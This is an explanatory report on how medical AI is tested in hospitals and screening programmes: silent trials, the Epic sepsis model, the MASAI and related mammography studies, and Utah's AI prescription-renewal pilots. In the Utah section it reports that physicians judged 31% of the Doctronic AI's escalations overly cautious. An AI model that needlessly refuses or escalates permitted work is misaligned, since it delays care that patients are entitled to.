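The team checked the final model's results by sex, side of the kidney, ultrasound machine and postal code. In every group, the model detected more than 90% of obstructed kidneys and correctly ruled out obstruction in more than half of the others. The team had aimed for 90% sensitivity because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful. But Kwong and colleagues describe no overall pass mark that the model had to reach to end the silent stage.

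The outcome data had weaknesses too. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if a surgeon operated on it, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. They also treated repeat scans of the same child as independent, so the sample holds less information than the same number of scans from different children would.

The first silent trial took five months. Kwong and colleagues don't give dates for the second, but the journal received their paper in April 2022, so the whole sequence took less than 21 months.

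### What published trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler et al., Nature Health, 2026), led from Adelaide University, searched for silent trials published between 2015 and 2025 and found 891 articles, 75 of which met its criteria. The trials overwhelmingly reported AUROC and similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the model's output against patients' actual clinical condition, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. The trials also paid less attention to how people would use the tool.

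Seventy-five published silent trials are few compared with the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by December 2025. Hospitals may run others without publishing them, but other kinds of published evidence are also scarce. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of those devices for clinical effectiveness.

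There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Tikhomirov complains in mivision's *Global Guidelines Needed For Safer AI Use In Medicine* that some trials used measures with no clinical value. The SickKids team looked beyond accuracy. They found that a prediction took less than a minute, and they surveyed 44 patients and families, 68% of whom supported using AI in their care. Some of the others feared AI would replace their contact with the doctor.

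In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance for these trials. They argue that hospitals lack evidence of how AI tools perform locally, and that a silent trial can supply it without affecting care. The trial can also test data security, alert thresholds, fairness to local patients and how well the tool fits into the working day. Melissa McCradden, who leads the group, wants silent trials to be a mandatory part of adopting medical AI. She also worked on the SickKids trial and the Adelaide review, so the case for silent trials comes partly from people who have built their research around them. The history of a widely used commercial product supports the group's argument about local evidence.

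### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 when they tested the model on close to 40,000 stays in their own hospital, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In that test, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

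Epic and the Michigan team had defined a correct prediction differently. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its start to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard if it picks up signs that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 patients that found the same mismatch between when the model received information and when clinicians needed a warning.

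A silent trial could have revealed this problem before launch, but only if the hospital had recorded when each warning came and when a clinician first acted. If it had calculated an AUROC using Epic's definition, it might well have reproduced Epic's figures.

The Michigan result didn't hold everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

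Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The table shows its performance at the threshold that caught 60% of cases.

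| Health system | Alert threshold | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median lead over clinicians, when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The new version improves on the first, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same four systems. It still reached 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues measured it against the moment clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. Those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from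 60% to about 42%.

By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

Wong and colleagues write that the ideal test would have run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. Instead they collected data after the new version went live, when its alerts could have prompted some of the antibiotics and cultures that the study used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed level, so the effect was probably small. Still, a silent trial is easiest before a hospital's staff come to rely on the model.

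### How many hospitals test on their own patients

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on local data, and another 15% did not know whether anyone had. 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had tested all or most for bias.

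These figures don't measure how many hospitals run silent trials. The survey asked what share of models someone had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", without asking when. A hospital would count if it tested a model two years after switching it on, or tested it only on old records. A small hospital could also count if its parent organization had tested the model at a big city hospital, even though the nine-hospital sepsis study suggests that results may not carry over from one hospital to another.

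Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 76% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, probably because building and testing take similar skills. A hospital that buys a model because it has no data scientists may have nobody to test it. Even large organizations can lack the facilities. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

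### Costs and withheld warnings

Much of the work comes before the first patient, when the hospital has to connect the model to its records, arrange secure storage and get approval from an ethics board. The work for each case depends on how the hospital learns the true outcome. Wong and colleagues could identify sepsis automatically from test results and orders, so adding a thousand more patients took little extra work. In the intensive care trial, someone has to visit the bedside. If each visit took ten minutes, visiting each of 1,200 children once would take 200 hours, or $10,000 at $50 an hour. Tonekaboni and colleagues limit the extra work by recruiting trainees who already assess risk on the unit.

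The hospital often has to pay for a silent trial itself. Kwong and colleagues advise having a senior clinician champion the project and secure funding. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test models locally. A vendor could spread the cost of testing over hundreds of customers, but tests at other hospitals cannot replace a local one. Small hospitals are at the greatest disadvantage because they face much the same setup work as a large hospital and wait longer to see enough cases.

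Randomized trials cost even more. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as one way to choose models before paying for a randomized trial. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues argue that conventional randomized trials are too slow and rigid for software that keeps changing. They propose rules for when problems found in routine monitoring should trigger a formal trial.

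A more serious objection is that a silent trial can hide correct warnings from doctors who have not noticed that a patient is ill. At MetroHealth, the second version of Epic's sepsis model correctly flagged about 1,100 sepsis patients in a little over a year, half of them at least 3.2 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. A six-month silent trial there would have hidden more than 500 of these correct warnings. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

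But the trial would also have hidden about four false alarms for every correct warning, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Before a trial, the hospital doesn't know whether hiding the warnings will deprive patients of useful ones or spare them harmful ones. In the first SickKids trial, the hidden output was useless, and acting on it could have led to painful tests for infants who did not need them.

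The objection gets stronger as good results come in. A hospital can respond with an exit rule that lets it end the silent trial once the evidence is sufficient, instead of after a fixed six months. It can also stagger the rollout. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a trial in which 13 centres in Brazil's public health system start using an AI tool in groups at different times. Centres still waiting provide the comparison, and every centre eventually gets the tool. Unlike a silent trial, this design exposes patients at the early centres to the tool's mistakes.

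## Breast screening: replacing the second reader

In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray that can show breast cancer before a woman notices it. Some programmes now give part of that work to AI. A hospital testing a sepsis model learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a cancer that screening misses can take two years or more to be found. Screening programmes therefore wait much longer to learn whether they can safely drop the second reading.

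### What double reading costs

In double reading, two radiologists each mark a mammogram as normal or suspicious. If either marks it as suspicious, radiologists usually discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. European guidelines recommend the second reading because it catches cancers that one reader misses. A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* put the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women.

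Assuming a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour, 1,000 second readings take 20 hours, and finding each extra cancer takes about 45 hours. That time may be well spent, since finding a cancer early can save a life, but many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to do the work. Germany also requires two independent readers, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that the workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

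A programme can have AI read every mammogram in place of one of the two radiologists, or use the AI's risk score to decide which mammograms need two radiologists and which need one. In both arrangements a radiologist still reads every mammogram, but the programme gives up a second person's check on the first.

### ScreenTrustCAD: three readers for every image

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) tested AI as an independent reader at a Stockholm hospital. From April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system from the Korean company Lunit read mammograms from 55,581 women without seeing each other's verdicts. Unlike in a silent trial, the AI's verdict affected care. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's markings on view.

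Because all three had read the same images, the team could work out what four different arrangements would have found.

| Initial readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The team had decided in advance to accept finding up to 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists would. One radiologist with AI found 4% more. This pair also flagged 21% more mammograms, but the extra flags were dismissed in discussion, and recalls fell by 4%. For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions.

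AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls, but radiologists still decided which of its flags to act on. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), Ilse Vejborg, who heads the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, describes a simulation without radiologists. False positives rose from 2,107 to 5,825 when the AI had to match the radiologists' sensitivity.

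ScreenTrustCAD could not compare the cancers each arrangement would have missed. If only the AI flagged a cancer, the woman went on to diagnosis, so the trial could not show what would have happened to her under two radiologists. That comparison requires separate groups of women.

### MASAI: a randomised trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, Transpara 1.7, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for mammograms that scored 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas.

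Lång and colleagues planned a safety check once the trial reached 80,000 women. They could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5, but the rate was 6.1. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates for the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

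| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **First 80,020 women analysed** | | |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| **Whole trial** | | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

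Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group. At 50 readings an hour, that saves about 740 hours, although the team did not measure how long the readings actually took.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that women are better off. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Lång and colleagues note that an older kind of detection software increased in situ findings by 34% in one study without finding more invasive cancers. The software also produced more false positives, and programmes could not justify using it.

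### Why the evaluation takes at least two years

An interval cancer is diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screen is due. MASAI also counted cancers that appeared within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Some interval cancers grow quickly after a mammogram that was truly normal. Others were already visible on the earlier mammogram, and Lång and colleagues report that 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs there. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that their rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

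Before the trial, the team decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI, weighing that risk against the saving in radiologists' work. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement narrowly passed. Gommers and colleagues did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and their result allows for an increase of about 0.3 per 1,000 women.

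The trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Recruiting at more hospitals would have shortened the 20 months of enrolment but not the two-year follow-up. The last women joined in December 2022, so the data could not be complete before December 2024. The results were published nearly five years after the first woman joined.

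An exit rule that covers this harm therefore takes at least two years to satisfy, even if the AI makes no mistakes. A programme that wants to act sooner must rely on old images, for which it already knows which women later developed cancer, or on early measures such as the detection rate.

### Denmark changed before the results

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, began using AI on 18 November 2021, when MASAI was still recruiting. Vejborg says the main goal was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. Buying and installing the system took three months.

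The region had tested the same version of Transpara on 114,421 past screening examinations with two years of follow-up, including 327 interval cancers. In that simulation, AI read the lowest-risk mammograms alone and recalled the highest-risk women directly. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for two radiologists, with 25% fewer false positives. The live programme was more cautious and had one radiologist read every low-risk mammogram and two read the rest. Only radiologists could recall a woman.

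*Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography* compares the year before the change with the year after. At first, a single radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 5, and the limit rose to 7 in May 2022. MedEd On The Go's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection in Danish Capital* reports that detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% of women, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third.

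These results are encouraging, but the region did not randomise women. The recall rate fell from 3.09% in the year before AI to 2.46% with AI, but it had been 2.5% in the previous screening round, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Vejborg notes that the share of women with a history of breast cancer surgery was about the same in both periods, so that does not explain the fall. Detection can also rise when women wait longer between screens, because cancers have more time to grow. Vejborg reports higher detection with AI at each of three lengths of wait, but the difference was statistically significant at only one.

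In February 2026, more than four years after the change, Vejborg still listed interval cancers under "Whats next?".

### Britain is running its own trial

The UK has kept two human readers as its standard while it tests AI. In early 2025 the government announced a trial called EDITH, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date. Recruitment began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, according to a Xinhua report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026). The health service will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

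The trial will include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its planned design in *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025). On some clinic days, two people will read each mammogram as usual. On others, AI will replace the second reader or decide which mammograms get one reader and which get two, much as in MASAI. The trial will look for an increase of at least one detected cancer per 1,000 women and allow no more than two extra recalls per 1,000.

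But the main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. Enrolment runs until November 2028, and the final analysis requires more than three years of follow-up or a second screening round for every woman. Three-year data on the last women enrolled would be complete in late 2031. The health service may therefore have to decide based on early measures, as Denmark did, although it will also have MASAI's interval-cancer result.

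The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, so each year of waiting forgoes a 44% cut in readings that would save roughly 37,000 hours of readers' time. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Whether the second reading ended on proof

Denmark dropped the second reading for most women before anyone had trial evidence on interval cancers. It based the decision on a large test with old images and on a shortage of staff. The decision now looks reasonable, because MASAI, a Swedish trial, later supported a similar arrangement with the same software. The Danish programme was also more careful in one respect, since a single radiologist read about 70% of its mammograms, compared with 92% in MASAI.

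The evidence is much stronger for a programme that adopts MASAI's arrangement now, but it is narrow. As of January 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The trial used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, and radiologists at a single centre read all the images. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but think differences between radiologists probably matter more than technical ones.

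Denmark has already moved to a newer version of the software, Transpara 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* ran the old and new versions on Norwegian mammograms and found that the new one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. This suggests the update did not make the sorting worse, though the comparison was not a new trial. Lång and colleagues plan to store the MASAI mammograms so researchers can run later versions on them. That would show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

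Other products need their own tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, where its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the team then ran the system at 12 sites without affecting care, it needed a new threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. Lunit's threshold in Stockholm also missed its target. The team there had aimed to find 2% more cancers, but the system found more than that.

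The effect of replacing the second reader also depends on local practice. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, another Danish simulation, describes lower detection as expected when AI replaced the second reader, because the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first. British women are screened about every three years, compared with every 18 months to two years in Sweden, so a missed cancer has longer to grow.

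### How the AI's score affects the radiologist

MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's score while they read mammograms, which can cause automation bias. Lång and colleagues showed them the score deliberately, to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and high scores to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. They respond to the worry about harmful bias by pointing out that the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

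That reply covers only unnecessary recalls. A radiologist who trusts a low score too much will pass a mammogram that shows cancer, and the cancer will be found later as an interval cancer. The final results are better evidence on this point because they include the interval-cancer rate, which did not exceed the limit despite any bias the scores caused during the trial.

Danish radiologists sometimes overruled a low AI score. By the end of 2022 they had recalled 215 of the 53,438 women in the low-risk group, and 14 of those recalled had cancer. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the last mammogram. The radiologists could compare the mammograms with earlier images, which the AI did not have.

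Habituation may become a bigger problem over time. In MASAI's safety analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 readings an hour, that is one cancer about every 100 hours, compared with one about every four hours under standard double reading. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show AI to be safe, radiologists could come to rely on it too much.

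In Stockholm the bias seems to have run the other way. The radiologists recalled 40% of the women flagged by at least one of two human readers, but only 27% of those flagged by the AI. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the radiologists tended to dismiss an AI flag when they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. If so, the study probably understated how many cancers the AI could help find. EDITH will track how readers' performance varies with their experience, the AI product, the length of a batch and the time they have spent reading.

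## Prescriptions by AI in Utah

In Utah's pilots of AI that prescribes medicines, physicians check the AI's decisions for a fixed number of patients, and then the checking becomes lighter. Regulators set that number, often at 250 or fewer, whereas the Danish and Swedish screening programmes tested AI on tens of thousands of women. The first pilot uses software from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions.

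A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive particular rules so a company can test an AI product on real customers. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

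### What the AI may renew

Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The list of about 190 eligible drugs includes blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

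A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. If they don't, it escalates the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

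### Three stages of review

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of physician review. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

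Some accounts of the review rules differ from the agreement. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, says the first stage covers 250 renewals of each drug class, but the agreement applies it to "the first 250 patients processed through the system". The drug list has at least nine classes, so the law firm's version would require at least 2,250 reviewed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires a review of every case in that stage.

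The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before the second stage begins, but they did not define consistent safety. Moving to the second stage therefore depends on a patient count and the officials' judgement.

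The company has a financial reason to want lighter review. Dinsmore puts the price of a renewal at $4. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds of it and leaves nothing for the company's other expenses.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then looked at the doubtful cases. If approval by either physician counts as agreement, the agreement rate rises to 97%.

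The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The pilot was still in its first stage, so the results should cover no more than 250 patients, although some patients renewed several drugs. If there were 250 cases, the AI recommended about 180 renewals. Physicians asked for more information in about 16 of those, and in about five, or just under 3%, neither physician approved. The true rate could plausibly be almost 6%.

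A request for a blood test doesn't mean the renewal would have harmed anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot's progress, reports no serious safety incidents in about the first three months. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but officials judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

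The more serious weakness is how the company produced the figures. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer may not have known anything was missing. The second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. If the company had also sent them a random share of the approved renewals, it would have learned how often the first reviewer missed a problem.

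The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This agreement is reassuring only if the reviewers were careful, because two people who skim a case will also agree most of the time. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which includes outside validation of the data Doctronic reported.

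### Why 99.2% became 91%

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study.

The two figures measure different things, so the drop to 91% doesn't show that the AI got worse. The study compared treatment plans for new complaints, while the Utah reviewers decided whether a patient should stay on an existing drug. The study's standard also seems to have been easy to meet. The AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in only 81% of cases, so in at least 91 of the 500 they disagreed about the diagnosis but still had matching plans. This can happen when the same advice suits several minor illnesses. Such matches are weak evidence that the AI would notice when a patient's kidneys no longer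 tolerate a blood pressure drug.

### What 250 patients can show

If physicians find no errors in 250 independent cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate. Since the AI escalates over a quarter of cases, those 250 would include about 180 renewals, so the bound on the rate of wrong renewals would be about 1.7%. If physicians also found no errors in the second stage, the bound for all 1,250 cases would be 0.24%.

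In the second stage, patients can receive a wrong renewal before a physician sees it. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 12 wrong renewals if each of the 1,000 patients renewed one drug. A prompt review limits the harm, because a physician who finds a mistake two days later can still phone the patient. In the third stage, most mistakes would go unseen. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and got five wrong, reviewers who sampled 5% to 10% of renewals would find about one mistake every two to four months.

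There is far less evidence for any single drug. With 190 drugs and 250 patients, each drug gets an average of 1.3 patients. Even if all the drugs were equally popular and each patient renewed only one, about 50 drugs would probably not come up in the first stage. By the end of the second stage, the average would rise to between six and seven. Even seven cases without an error leave an upper bound of 35% on the error rate.

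Showing that each drug's error rate is at most 1% would take about 57,000 patients. This is probably more caution than necessary, because much of the work is the same for every drug. A system that reliably matches names, reads labels and asks about allergies will do so for most drugs on the list. But results pooled across drugs can't rule out a serious problem with one unusual drug.

After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about several drugs on the list, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide and other drugs for irregular heartbeat. According to slides for the medical board, the pilot has since dropped one drug, presumably flecainide. People who knew the drug raised the concern without waiting for cases from the first stage, when an average drug would have had only one or two patients, far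 too few to reveal a rare danger.

For some other drugs, the memorandum also proposed checks that would continue at every stage of the pilot. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would also need blood tests. These proposals seem inconsistent with the memorandum's statement that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

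Changes to the software also make the early results less useful. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. Escalations that physicians considered unnecessary made up about 9% of all cases, so the change could help many patients. But those patients would get renewals from a version of the system that physicians had not checked on the first 250 patients. Officials said they were in no hurry to make the system less cautious. Pavelle also hopes to add drugs to the list, and the agreement's patient counts don't include a separate 250 patients for each new drug.

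Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of this kind of expansion. She argued that once an organization has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and interactions. Without that, patients might stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years.

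The Department of Commerce refused the next day. It replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. The state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and the department invited the board to examine the data. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

The reply answers the board's concern about the first stage, as long as the reviews are careful, but not about later stages, in which the AI would send renewals to pharmacies without prior approval. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber even then. A patient could therefore receive a bottle with the name of a physician who had never looked at the case.

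Responsibility for mistakes was also unclear at first. The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue, and Drug Topics reports that Doctronic has accepted liability for itself and its physicians. But according to the memorandum, the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

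A cap like that would greatly raise the error rate at which reviews break even for the company. Suppose a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. If a wrong renewal causes $10,000 of harm, reviews are worthwhile if the AI errs more than once in 1,600 renewals. A company that pays only $200 per error would save money by ending the reviews if the AI errs less than once in 32 renewals.

### How carefully do people renew prescriptions?

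The strongest argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals often get little attention. The memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient's recent test results. Telehealth companies usually can't see the earlier records of people whose drugs they renew. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

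Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that patients who email for renewals are asking already overloaded clinicians to do unpaid work. Many long-term prescriptions also change little. In a blog post quoted by Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic argues, for example, that it takes little clinical judgement to renew a blood pressure drug that someone has taken for two years with no changes.

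On this view, the AI should have to match a busy clinician rather than an ideal one. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument about surgical robots. Waiting can also harm patients, who may stop taking their medicine if they can't get a renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking medicines as prescribed. The AI could prevent only some of these, since people skip medicines for many reasons besides a missing renewal. After three months the office had no robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later stages.

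The comparison lacks a crucial number, the error rate of clinicians who renew prescriptions. According to the memorandum, there is little national data on how closely they look at each renewal. The memorandum also lists reasons why the comparison may favor the AI. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past records also matter most in long-term illness, because the right dose can depend on gradual changes in kidney function or blood pressure.

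The office used the comparison to decide whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. It recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why any patients decline. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who may need the service most.

But if physicians usually approve refills with little thought, Doctronic's reviewers may do so too, and their agreement with the AI would be weak evidence of safety. They asked for more information in 9% of cases, so they weren't approving everything. A fairer test would send the same requests to the AI and to an ordinary clinic. Independent physicians with access to the full records would then judge both decisions without knowing which was which, producing an error rate for each.

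### The other pilots, and how far they have got

Utah has used similar counts for other companies' AI. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, and Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for acne. A fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes Legion's stages, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's.

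| Pilot | Physician reviews before dispatch | Physician reviews afterwards | Later review | Error bound after each of the first two stages, if no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals a month | 1.2%, then 0.24% |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | 1.2%, then 0.24% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample | 3%, then 0.6% |

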